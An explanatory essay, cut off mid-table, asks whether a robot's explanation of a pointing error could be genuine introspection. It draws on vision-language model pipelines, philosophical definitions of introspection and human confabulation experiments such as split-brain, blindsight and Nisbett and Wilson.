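# Human and Machine Self-Reports About Perception: What a Robot's Explanation of a Pointing Error Shows About Introspection

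## Where a robot's explanation of its pointing error could come from

A self-report is a statement that a person or a system makes about its own perception, state or reasons. "My tooth hurts" is a self-report, and so is "sorry, I thought you were someone else". People mostly believe each other's self-reports because the speaker seems better placed than anyone else to know. Robots now produce self-reports too. Many of them run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, including coordinates for pointing. Such a network can fluently answer questions about its own mistakes, but it is much less clear what those answers are evidence of.

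Suppose a blue cup and a green cup stand on a table, and a shelf casts a shadow over the green one. A person asks a robot to point at the blue cup, but it points at the green one. When the person asks why, the robot answers, "I mistook the green cup for the blue one because of the shadow."

The person already knew that the robot had picked the wrong cup. The robot's answer adds that it mistook green for blue and that the shadow caused the mistake. Both claims are about what happened a few seconds earlier in the robot's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. If those activations shaped the answer, the person has learned something a bystander couldn't have told them. Otherwise, the answer is a confabulation, an explanation that sounds sincere but doesn't come from access to the real cause.

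A confabulation can still be true. A visitor who glances at the table and guesses that the shadow caused the error may well be right. So checking that the robot's explanation is true would not show where it came from, which matters a good deal when deciding whether to believe the robot's next explanation.

### From camera image to moving arm

The robot starts with a camera image and an instruction. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Molmo2 models, in which a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels and the encoder merges four patches into one "image token". A language model then processes the image tokens together with the words of the instruction, through a stack of layers. If the network distinguishes green from blue, the distinction is somewhere in the numbers those layers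 compute.

Then the model has to produce a location, which most vision-language models write as ordinary text. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developer documentation for a current family of robot models, describes the format as a list of labeled points, each a pair of numbers from 0 to 1000 with the vertical coordinate first. For the two cups, the output might be [430, 610] with the label "blue cup".

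Clark and colleagues replace the digits with a direct choice among image tokens. Their model emits a special pointing token, computes a query vector $q$ from that token's internal state, and scores every image token at once:

$$s = \frac{K^{\top} q}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $K$ holds one vector for each image token and $M$ is the length of those vectors. The model selects the image token with the highest score, and two further tokens narrow the point down to about 4.7 pixels. An engineer can print out the few scores that determine which cup a model like this chooses, whereas no single score records the choice in a model that writes coordinates as text.

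Ordinary software takes over from there. In the system of *A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (2026), a program searches the model's text for a pair of numbers and converts them with the pinhole camera model. In that model a pixel $(u, v)$ at depth $Z$ lies at

$$X = \frac{(u - c_x)\,Z}{f_x}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,Z}{f_y}$$

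where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the optical centre of the image. A calibration with printed markers then translates the camera's coordinates into the robot's. Any of these steps can fail. *Pointing-VLA* (2026) counts the parsing of the text alone as an extra dependency, one that does nothing to ensure that the model chose the right spot.

A second network often drives the arm. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots pair a planning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns the plan into low-level movement commands. The models that Google DeepMind (2026) launched on 30 July follow this pattern. Its product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describes a model that talks, perceives and plans, but leaves the movement to whichever VLA the robot has. The same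 page claims that the model "can explain its thinking and actions", although the VLA, a separate network, produces the actions.

When the person asks why the robot pointed to the wrong place, the question joins the conversation as more text, and the language model generates an answer piece by piece, just as it generated the coordinates. The usual design has no separate component for looking back at how the model produced those coordinates. But the model keeps or recomputes intermediate numbers for everything earlier in the conversation, and each new word can draw on them, so the state behind the pointing could reach the explanation. Whether it does is an empirical question. It can't if the software makes a fresh call with a new photograph or passes the question to a different model, because the numbers behind the pointing are then unavailable.

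Designers can also delete part of a robot's history on purpose. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a simulated arm and deleted most of the history, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only one model got significantly worse. A robot can evidently work without much of its history, but if someone asks it about a deleted moment, it has to reconstruct the answer.

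### Four places for the fault

The constructed robot could have aimed at the green cup for quite different reasons. The error's fault location is the stage at which it arose.

| Fault location | What went wrong | Is "I mistook the green cup for the blue one" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The network classified the green cup as blue | Yes |
| Reference | It had the colours right but tied the request to the wrong cup, say because of an earlier remark about "the blue one" | No |
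| Localisation | It had the right cup but produced the wrong coordinates | No |
| Execution | The coordinates were right and the arm missed | No |

A log of the coordinates helps a little in locating the fault. If the coordinates lie on the blue cup, the fault came later, in the conversion or the arm. If they lie on the green cup, the fault could be in recognition, reference or localisation, and the label "blue cup" is compatible with all three.

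Berman and colleagues describe a case where the distinction matters. They had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a four-legged robot through an office, with a crosshair drawn on the camera view. The model identified a small trash can but stated that it was left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, when it was directly ahead. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. If the model had later said "I failed to recognise the trash can", that explanation would have been plausible but false, because the model had identified the can and misjudged its position.

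Execution faults pose a different problem for self-reports. When a separate VLA or controller moves the arm, the talking model's internal state does not contain the fault. The model can detect the miss only through the camera or other feedback, as a bystander would. Such faults are fairly common. *Point What You Mean* (2025) reports that vision-language models can localise objects with 60–70% accuracy, while VLAs working from text alone succeed in only 25% of manipulation tasks. The gap is probably smaller for pointing, which is easier than manipulation.

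### Which mistakes pointing models make

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *BEAR*, a benchmark of 4,469 questions on skills that robots need, including pointing. In a pointing question, a model receives an image and a request, and returns a pair of coordinates. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the outline of the target. GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 63%, and GPT-4o scored 34%. The team then sorted GPT-4o's failures by type.

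For plain objects ("locate the bed frame"), most failures were localisation errors, in which the model's output described roughly the right region but the point landed slightly off the target. The other large group was visual reasoning errors, in which the model confused one object with another or reasoned about the wrong place. These made up a larger share of failures when the request involved a spatial relation, such as the mug to the left of the laptop, and a still larger share when it asked for part of an object, such as the handle of a cup.

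That "visual reasoning" category combines recognition and reference errors. A parallel analysis, in which GPT-4o had to draw a box around the target, separates them better. Among complete misses on requests with a spatial relation, 54% were localisation errors, 30% came from misunderstanding the relation (a reference fault), 8% from identifying the wrong type of object, and 8% from a wrong idea of where the object was. For object parts, 75% were localisation errors and 25% were identification errors.

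The constructed robot more likely failed at recognition or reference than at localisation, unless the cups were nearly touching. Localisation errors for plain objects are typically near misses, but this robot aimed squarely at the middle of the wrong cup. Models do mix up colours. In another task, where GPT-4o had to choose which coloured arrow a robot hand should follow, 20% of its errors came from confusing the colours, including blue with green.

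GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models may make a different mix of errors. On Point-Bench, a different test, models still point less accurately than people. Clark and colleagues report 70.7% for their own model, the best in their comparison, and 89.1% for people.

A bigger worry is how Qi and colleagues sorted the failures. They instructed GPT-4o to write out its reasoning first, and they define a localisation error as a case where the model reasons correctly about the approximate place and then misses. They therefore assume that the written reasoning is a fair record of what the network was doing, which is also what is in doubt when a robot explains itself. Their results give some reason to doubt this assumption, because in a task about the movement of human hands, the final answer contradicted the model's reasoning in 20% of the errors.

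Models also point differently when they write out their reasoning first. Six of the eight proprietary models in the study became less accurate (Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 51% to 45%), GPT-5 stayed about the same, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved. So the failures in the analysis may differ from those of a model that points without writing out its reasoning.

### Five sources for one sentence

Suppose the robot's answer is exactly the one in the constructed example. At least five things could have produced it.

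1. The model may have taken a fresh look at the image. The picture is still in the conversation, or the camera supplies a new one, and it shows a green cup with a shadow across it. Someone who came into the room after the mistake could build the sentence from that.
2. It may have drawn on the transcript of its own output. The transcript holds the label "blue cup", and then a person's complaint about the green one. Put those together and "I mistook the green cup for the blue one" follows without any access to the original error. Sometimes the transcript offers very little: in the benchmark *Point-It-Out* (2025), the prompt for one model forbids any text besides the points.
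3. It may have used general knowledge of how robots err. Shadows are an obvious suspect, and Google itself warns developers that lighting and low colour contrast can affect detection. Such knowledge can pass for observation. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the red dot on a keyboard, its output noted that the dot usually sits in the middle, near the G, H and B keys, then presented this as something observed, and gave a box that missed the dot entirely.
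4. The sentence may be a phrase learned in training. "I mistook X for Y because of Z" is how people excuse this kind of slip, and a model trained on human writing can fill in the blanks with whatever the conversation mentions. It might blame a shadow in an evenly lit room.
5. The answer may have come from the internal state that caused the error. On this account the network's numbers for the green cup encoded it as blue, that encoding steered the pointing, and the same encoding, still available, shaped the explanation.

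Only the last of these would be introspection, which roughly means learning about one's own current state by a route that depends on that state and is not open to outside observers (stricter and looser definitions exist). The robot's wording is identical in all five cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The cases differ in whether the explanation would change if the error had a different cause. Suppose the network had encoded the green cup as green and the error had occurred when it produced the digits. An introspective answer would then have changed, perhaps to "I had the right cup and gave the wrong position". An answer based on the picture, the transcript or a stock phrase would have stayed the same, because none of those had changed.

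A single sentence can also combine sources. A robot might know by introspection that it was in the state "this cup is blue" but have no access to why, so its claim that the shadow was responsible could be a guess. To know that, it would need to know that it would have got the colour right without the shadow, and an encoding of "blue" need not include that information.

A false report does not show whether the model was reporting an internal estimate either. In the physical trials of Berman and colleagues, the robot had to walk to a table marked with a large blue X. With some older models, the robot drifted off course and eventually moved away from the table while the model's output described it as getting nearer. This description was false, but it may have accurately reflected a mistaken internal estimate of the distance. Alternatively, the model may have had no such estimate and produced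 what a robot walking to a table would normally be expected to report.

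## What would make a self-report introspective

People who want to say what they see on a table usually look at the table, not into their own minds. Gareth Evans made a similar observation about belief in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone wondering whether she believes a third world war is coming thinks about world politics and pays no particular attention to herself. Philosophers call this the transparency view because attention seems to pass through the mental state to whatever the state is about.

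Fred Dretske applied the idea to perception in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He compared self-knowledge to learning one's weight from a bathroom scale, where a person looks at one thing and learns a fact about another. Someone who looks at a blue cup and knows a little about seeing can learn that she is having an experience of blue without inspecting the experience. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), stated such procedures as rules. His rule for belief is roughly "if p, believe that you believe that p". Following this rule produces a true belief, even though many things are true without anyone believing them, because a person must take p to be true to follow it and so already believes p.

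A robot could produce "I see a blue cup" by classifying an object as a blue cup and putting "I see" before the label. Image-captioning software does nearly the same thing. The sentence could be true and still be poor evidence that the robot can introspect.

The report "I mistook the green cup for the blue one" requires more than looking at the table, because the mistake isn't visible there. Even so, a person may be able to discover it without looking inward. If she remembers a blue cup under the shelf, sees a green one there now and knows that nobody swapped them, she can infer that she got the colour wrong. Her memory and what she sees now are both about cups rather than her own mind. But the inference depends on a trace of how the cup looked to her at the time, which a bystander doesn't have. A robot could make the same inference only if the numbers its network computed while pointing still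 influence its answer. Otherwise it has to learn of the mistake from the person's complaint.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people have no direct access to their own judgments and decisions. They work out what they think by interpreting their own behaviour, circumstances, mental images and inner speech. They do this with the same faculty they use to understand other people, though they have more data about themselves. Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states, which he thinks this faculty receives directly.

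His distinction separates two claims in the robot's sentence. A person who said it could know directly that the cup had looked blue to her, but her claim that the shadow was responsible would be an interpretation, and she might not notice the difference. On this theory, people confabulate when they interpret themselves from poor or misleading data. A robot that explains itself from a photograph and a transcript is doing something similar with even less data.

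Daniel Dennett discussed the possible self-reports of a real robot, Shakey, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Nils Nilsson and colleagues built Shakey, a box on wheels with a television camera, at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. When someone typed "push the box off the platform", Shakey would find the box and push it off. To tell boxes from pyramids, its software turned the camera image into an array of zeros and ones, found the boundaries between light and dark, reduced them to a line drawing and examined the corners. A Y-shaped corner, where three edges meet, indicated a box.

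Dennett imagined three answers Shakey might give if asked how it told boxes from pyramids. It might say that it searches long strings of digits for patterns, that it draws lines around the edges in its mind's eye and then looks for a Y, or that some things just look boxy and it has no idea why. Each answer is defensible at some level of detail. The answer Shakey would give depends on how its designers connect its speech to its vision, and Dennett saw good engineering reasons to keep that connection shallow.

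A programmer could attach any of the three sentences to the same corner detector. The detector would then cause that sentence every time, even if the sentence described it badly. A more detailed answer isn't necessarily better, either. McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, points out that people are unconscious of what their brains do when they process visual information. "It just looked blue" may be all an honest person can say, and a robot that gives a more detailed account needs more evidence to support it.

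### How loose can the causal link be?

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately undemanding definition, in the spirit of theories that people interpret themselves. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition does not require consciousness or direct access.

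The criterion does exclude some reports. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They attributed the whole description to mimicry of human writers. But they accept a correct report of the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, as introspective. The temperature affects the style of the text, and the model infers the temperature from that style.

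So the causal route may pass through text that the model writes and then reads. Suppose the constructed robot had written "the blue cup is the one under the shelf" before giving its coordinates. If it later used that line to conclude that it had mistaken the green cup for the blue one, the explanation could qualify as introspective. The label "blue cup" alone would support the explanation much less, because it is consistent with a fault in any of several places.

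The robot points in one turn and explains itself in the next, which creates a difficulty even for this permissive definition. Any language model can be given another model's conversation and continue it as though it had been the speaker all along. Comșa and Shanahan concede that a report about an earlier turn may therefore not be valid introspection, and they kept their own examples within a single response.

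Other critics think that the definition is far too broad. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, treats it together with a similar proposal by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. She describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust to one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors and regulates itself and reports its states, yet nobody would call that introspection. Defenders can reply that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Zakharova answers that this changes only what the system monitors, and that the mechanism could be the same.

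Robots already do plenty of this kind of monitoring. When a motor controller reports an overheated joint, the report is accurate and the heat causes it. The objection succeeds against anyone who wants "introspection" to refer to something special about minds. It matters less to a repair engineer, who would welcome a robot that monitored its colour classification as dependably as a thermostat monitors room temperature.

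Zakharova has another objection that also applies to robots. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that infers its temperature from a paragraph lacks this immunity, because the paragraph could have come from another model. She compares it to a person who rereads her own paragraph about elephants and decides from its style that she must have been anxious. The robot's software might likewise pass the question "why?" to a different model from the one that pointed. If that model answered "I mistook the green cup for the blue one", it could be right about the error but would be wrong about which model made it.

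Her most sweeping argument is that language models have no persisting subject that could introspect, since only a record of the conversation connects one turn with the next. This somewhat understates the connection, since the network may also keep or recompute its activations for earlier turns. In any case, the argument would count against the robot's explanation however it was produced, so we can't use it to distinguish a report based on the robot's internal state from a lucky guess.

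Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, closes the route through the model's own writing. He requires a self-report to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true. The robot's network really did classify the green cup as blue.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state it describes. If the network had classified the cup correctly and then produced the wrong digits, the robot would have given a different explanation.
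- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's earlier output. The robot did not work out its mistake from its own transcript.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. Something in the network represented "I took that cup for the blue one", and the sentence came from there.

A self-report can easily be accurate without being grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without examining itself. The temperature report that Comșa and Shanahan accept as introspective fails the internality criterion, because the model infers the setting from its own text. This disagreement matters for any robot that writes out its reasoning before it points. Rereading that reasoning might give a useful explanation, but Lindsey would not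 count it as introspection.

### Knowing more than an outsider

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care whether the route is internal. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, and he correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so his report meets the lightweight definition. But anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. If a model's self-reports are like that, a developer learns nothing from them that an external evaluator couldn't find out.

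They therefore define introspection by comparison. A system introspects if it learns about its own internal states more reliably than an outsider "without special knowledge" of the situation could, using the same amount of computation or less. In symbols, if $r$ is reliability and $c$ is computational cost, a process $P$ that the system uses on itself is introspective when

$$r(P) > r(Q) \quad \text{for every third-party process } Q \text{ with } c(Q) \le c(P)$$

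The process can often be wrong, as long as it is more reliable than the alternatives. When Song and colleagues applied this standard to models' reports of their own temperature, the models had no advantage over other models.

For the robot, the natural third party is an observer model, a second model given the same photograph, request, coordinates and complaint. If the observer model locates the fault as often as the robot does, the robot's explanations fail the test. The robot could be right about the green cup without having any advantage over the observer model, so the test has to compare their reliability over many cases.

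Whether a system has privileged access depends a lot on what the outsider is allowed to do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access by comparison with an outsider who has only the model's input and output texts. A model has this access to a quantity if the outsider can't reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. An outsider who could also run experiments might learn more. With the constructed robot, they could move the lamp, set out the same cups and ask the robot to point another fifty times, and they might end up knowing much more about the shadow's effect than the robot did.

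The limit on computation in Song and colleagues' definition excludes the fifty trials, but it creates another problem. An engineer might train a probe, a small classifier that reads "blue" or "green" from the network's activations. Once trained, the probe could use less computation than the robot needs to generate a full sentence. Taken literally, the definition would then imply that the robot does not introspect, even if its sentence came from exactly the state that the probe had found. The phrase "without special knowledge" may exclude the engineer, and Song and colleagues do count a case where a third party would need a probe that uses a lot of computation. Still, it would be odd for a robot's capacity for introspection to depend on whether someone had built a more efficient probe.

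### States about states

A system's report can depend on its internal state, by an internal route, even if the system hasn't recognised anything about itself. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to produce the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any speaker would, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The answer is true, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out.

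"Because of the shadow" could arise in the same way. The photograph contains a shadow, so the network has a pattern of activity for shadows. When the network completes the phrase "because of the", that pattern would supply the noun. The word would depend on a real internal state, but it would show only that the robot had processed a shadow.

To get around this problem, Lindsey asks questions that a model can't answer just by expressing the state in words. When the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, an urge to produce "love" doesn't directly yield "yes". The model must also register that it has the thought. He used such questions in experiments with concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state. He acknowledges that they provide only indirect evidence for metacognitive representations.

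Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that an extra step is enough. They set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. The report must rest on privileged access, meaning that the input alone isn't enough to produce it. It must also involve second-order computation, meaning that the system produces it from a state that represents something about another of its states. Privileged access doesn't guarantee second-order computation, because a neural network uses its internal states for everything it does. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

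They compare the distinction to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state (roughly, the overall size of its numbers) passes a threshold. If tampering reliably raises the norm, the rule will reliably report tampering. The rule has a direct causal connection to the model's internal state, but it need not represent that state as a state of the model. Similarly, a bimetallic strip bends with the temperature, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it as one.

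A similar rule would do for the cups. Let the network compute one score for "blue" and one for "green". Whenever the two scores were nearly equal and a person later complains, the rule prints "I mistook the green cup for the blue one". It might be right most of the time, and a bystander without access to the scores couldn't match it. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the robot represented its own uncertainty or error, and they describe what would strengthen the case:

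- The state should generalise as its supposed content requires. If it represents "I may have the colour wrong", it should also appear with red and orange boxes in bad light.
- Other processes should use it as information about the robot's own processing. The robot might hesitate before pointing, or ask whether the person meant the cup under the shelf.
- It should come apart from the cue that normally activates it. Researchers could look at cases where the scores were close but the choice was right, and where the network was confidently wrong.

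None of this would be conclusive. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. For someone who only wants to know why the robot picked the wrong cup, the simple rule may be good enough. The difference matters when the robot makes a kind of mistake that the rule doesn't cover, such as misjudging a distance. The rule would give no explanation or a wrong one, while a robot with a more general representation of its own errors might still report something useful.

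### Would people pass?

A woman who points at the green cup might give the robot's explanation word for word. A bystander can see where she pointed, but he can't tell whether she misheard the request, misjudged the colour or was thinking about something else. She can often tell which of these happened, and her explanation, such as "I thought you said green" or "it looked blue to me", will probably be right more often than his. So her claim that she mistook the colour has a good chance of meeting the standard of Song and colleagues.

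The woman has no obvious advantage over the bystander in judging whether the shadow caused her mistake. He can see the shadow as well as she can, they both know that shadows change how colours look, and remembering that the cup looked blue doesn't tell her why it did. If people can't meet the standard for the half of the sentence about the shadow, it is hardly fair to fail the robot for not meeting it. A robot that could reliably report only that it had misjudged the colour would already be doing about as well as the woman.

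Internality is harder to apply to people. Much of what they know about their own thinking seems to come from inner speech. Nobody else hears it, but it works a little like output, because a person produces a sentence and then reacts to it. Comșa and Shanahan liken inner speech to the hidden reasoning text of recent models. If a criterion excludes everything a model learns from its own hidden text, applying it consistently might also exclude much of what people ordinarily call introspection.

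Second-order computation is the condition that people are most likely to fail. If Byrne is right, the woman knows how the cup looked by recalling the cup, and she forms a thought about her own seeing without using an inner scanner. If Carruthers is right, she interpreted herself. Singh and colleagues explicitly set such theories aside because they are addressing the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. They also say that research on human metacognition has produced largely negative results. A robot that fails their strong standard may therefore be no different from a person in that respect.

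Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may introspect, potentially better than people do. This is easier to believe if introspection is mostly self-interpretation than if it requires information that no outsider could get from the model's transcript. A model with a complete transcript can interpret itself using a more exact record of what it wrote than most people have of what they said.

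### The definitions and the five sources

The table applies the definitions for language models to the claim "I mistook the green cup for the blue one". It assumes the network classified the green cup as blue, so the claim is true in every row. For "because of the shadow" to also qualify as introspective, the network would need a state that reflected the shadow's part in the error, such as an estimate that the light was too poor to judge the colour.

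| Source of the explanation | Comșa and Shanahan | Lindsey | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh look at the image | No: the state behind the error plays no part | No: not grounded | No: an outsider can look too | No: the input is enough |
| The transcript of its own output | Possibly, if the misclassification shaped the text and the change of turn doesn't matter | No: not internal | No: an outsider can read it too | No: the transcript is now part of the input |
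| General knowledge of how robots err | No: no link to this error | No: not grounded | No: outsiders have the same knowledge | No: no privileged access |
| A phrase learned in training | No: mimicry | No: not grounded | No: no advantage over a guess | No: no privileged access |
| The internal state that caused the error | Yes | Only if the model registered the state before or while reporting it | Only if such reports beat every equally cheap outside method | Only if the input alone was not enough and a second-order state produced the report |

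## Human experiments in which pointing, seeing and explaining come apart

Surgery, brain damage and a few experimental tricks can break the connection between what guides a person's hand and what informs their words. Most people assume this connection is intact when a woman points at the green cup and says "it looked blue to me". In cases where it is broken, the experimenter often knows what caused a movement or a choice, and can check the person's explanation against it.

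### The shovel and the chicken coop

Surgeons sometimes treat intractable epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only his right hemisphere, which controls his left hand. A picture to the right reaches only his left hemisphere, which controls his right hand and usually produces his speech.

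Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement in an experiment that resembles the robot's situation. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes how one patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. He then pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, both sensible choices. When the experimenter asked why, he said it was simple, because the claw went with the chicken and, as *Creative brains* also recounts, the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop.

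The patient's speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. But he could see his hand pointing at a shovel, he remembered a chicken claw, and he knew what people do with shovels on farms. That was enough for him to make up a plausible explanation instead of saying "I don't know". A listener could not have told from his wording that he had made it up.

*A little history goes a long way* describes similar behaviour in a patient who could read with his right hemisphere. When the experimenter sent that hemisphere the written command "stand up", the patient stood. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." But patients don't always have an answer. *Split-Brain* recounts a recorded demonstration in which the word "Texas" was sent to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe. He then drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but his comments showed that he had no idea why.

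These are single episodes from a few unusual patients, so we can't tell from them how often such patients invent a reason rather than admit ignorance. The separation between the hemispheres is also less complete than the classic account suggests. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, split-brain patients can say that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. The speaking hemisphere may therefore know that there was a picture on the left without knowing what it showed.

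Carruthers uses such cases to question introspection in healthy people. As Peters sets out the argument, Joe had the impression of knowing his own intention when he had made it up, so for all anyone can tell, healthy people may have the same false impression. This is a fair warning against relying on how introspection feels. But the experiment worked because these patients lacked the intact corpus callosum that healthy people have. It shows that a person can lack access to a cause without noticing, but it doesn't show how common this is in everyone else.

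### Accurate hands and poor reports

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can't see anything in part of their visual field. Pöppel, Held and Frost asked such patients to guess where a light had appeared and point there. The patients pointed to the right place while insisting that they saw nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with demonstrating it first.

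*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises experiments with DB, Weiskrantz's best-known patient. DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements corresponded only weakly to its position. When he reached for the target with a finger instead, the correspondence was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at rates well above chance.

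So a person can honestly report seeing nothing even though his brain has registered something. Anyone who relied on DB's words alone would have missed his ability. Unlike the patient with the shovel, DB did not need to invent anything, because the experimenters had told him to guess and, from his point of view, he was guessing.

Blindness in these patients varies in degree. *Unconscious knowledge* distinguishes patients who deny any awareness of the target from those who are aware of something but don't experience it as seeing. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, two of eight patients with cerebral blindness reported perceiving more than 90% of the targets in their supposedly blind field. Researchers therefore have to ask each patient what they noticed rather than infer it from a brain scan.

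Carbon monoxide poisoning had left patient DF unable to recognise shapes, although she wasn't blind. David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and colleagues showed her a disc with a large slot, which they turned to different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* recounts that her descriptions of the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. Yet she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot when asked. Video recordings showed that she began turning her hand the right way as soon as she reached out, so she was not finding the angle by touch.

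Goodale and colleagues tested whether her only trouble was putting the angle into words by asking her to hold a card in place and turn it to match the slot. She could not do this, but she posted the same card through the slot accurately. Her difficulty therefore extended to reporting the angle with her hand.

Goodale and Milner explained the result with two visual pathways. Their hypothesis, reviewed by Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, is that a ventral stream constructs what we consciously see and a dorsal stream controls actions such as grasping. DF's damage was mainly to the ventral stream. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, have roughly the opposite trouble. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* describes them as able to talk fluently about what they see but severely impaired when acting on it.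 Such a person might identify the blue cup correctly but reach to one side of it. She would not have mistaken the green cup for the blue one, so she would probably be right if she said "I knew which cup it was, but my hand went wrong".

The two conditions are not exact opposites. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, note that DF's reaching and grasping deteriorate when the target is off to the side, and that she also has a small lesion in the parietal cortex, where damage can cause optic ataxia. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that when she was free to look at the targets, she pointed as well as healthy people except when using her right hand to point at a target far to the right.

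A more basic dispute is over what separates the tasks DF can do from those she can't. *Sharing the World* describes an experiment in which Thomas Schenk asked her to judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger. She managed this, but did badly when she had to judge which dot was nearer to a cross. Both tasks are perceptual judgments, so a simple division between acting and reporting doesn't fit. She may be able to use positions relative to her own hand both to act and to report, but not positions relative to other objects. Either way, she could turn her hand to match the angle of the slot but couldn't report that angle.

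### Misreporting one's own hand

Healthy people can also be wrong about their own movements. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw a straight line away from themselves on a tablet. Participants couldn't see their hand, only a line that a computer drew from its movements. On some trials the computer tilted that line to the left or right, and people moved their hand the other way to make the line look straight. When asked which way their hand had gone, they mostly gave the direction of the line on the screen. They had corrected for the tilt without knowing it, or at least without knowing by how much.

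Researchers still use this kind of conflict. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, participants steer a cursor with a hand or by tilting the whole body, and the computer rotates the cursor's path by 7.5 to 30 degrees on 75% of trials.

Another experiment suggests that people have some internal information about their movements and don't rely only on what they see on the screen. In *Action Evaluation Is Modulated Dominantly by Internal Sensorimotor Information*, a signal that participants could not consciously see changed the speed of their movements about 200 milliseconds later. Participants then rated how smooth the action had felt. The ratings followed the change in speed, and for most people they depended more on this change than on how far they had ended up from the target, even though the miss was the more obvious clue.

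These participants were reporting something real about their own movement while having no access to what had caused it.

People's awareness of their own movements may also be adjustable. In *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, magnetic stimulation that interfered with part of the right premotor cortex increased this awareness in healthy people. The study had only 14 participants, so the result should be replicated before other work relies on it.

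### Stockings, power saws and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

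People can also blame something that had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students who had heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The saw resembles the shadow on the green cup because both are noticeable, both could plausibly interfere, and a person looking for an excuse would quickly find either one.

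Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible. If that is right, outsiders who know the situation only from a description should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about a job applicant and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The researchers varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each detail affected the judgments. They then compared those effects with what readers said had influenced them, and with the guesses of observers who had never seen a file.

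| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
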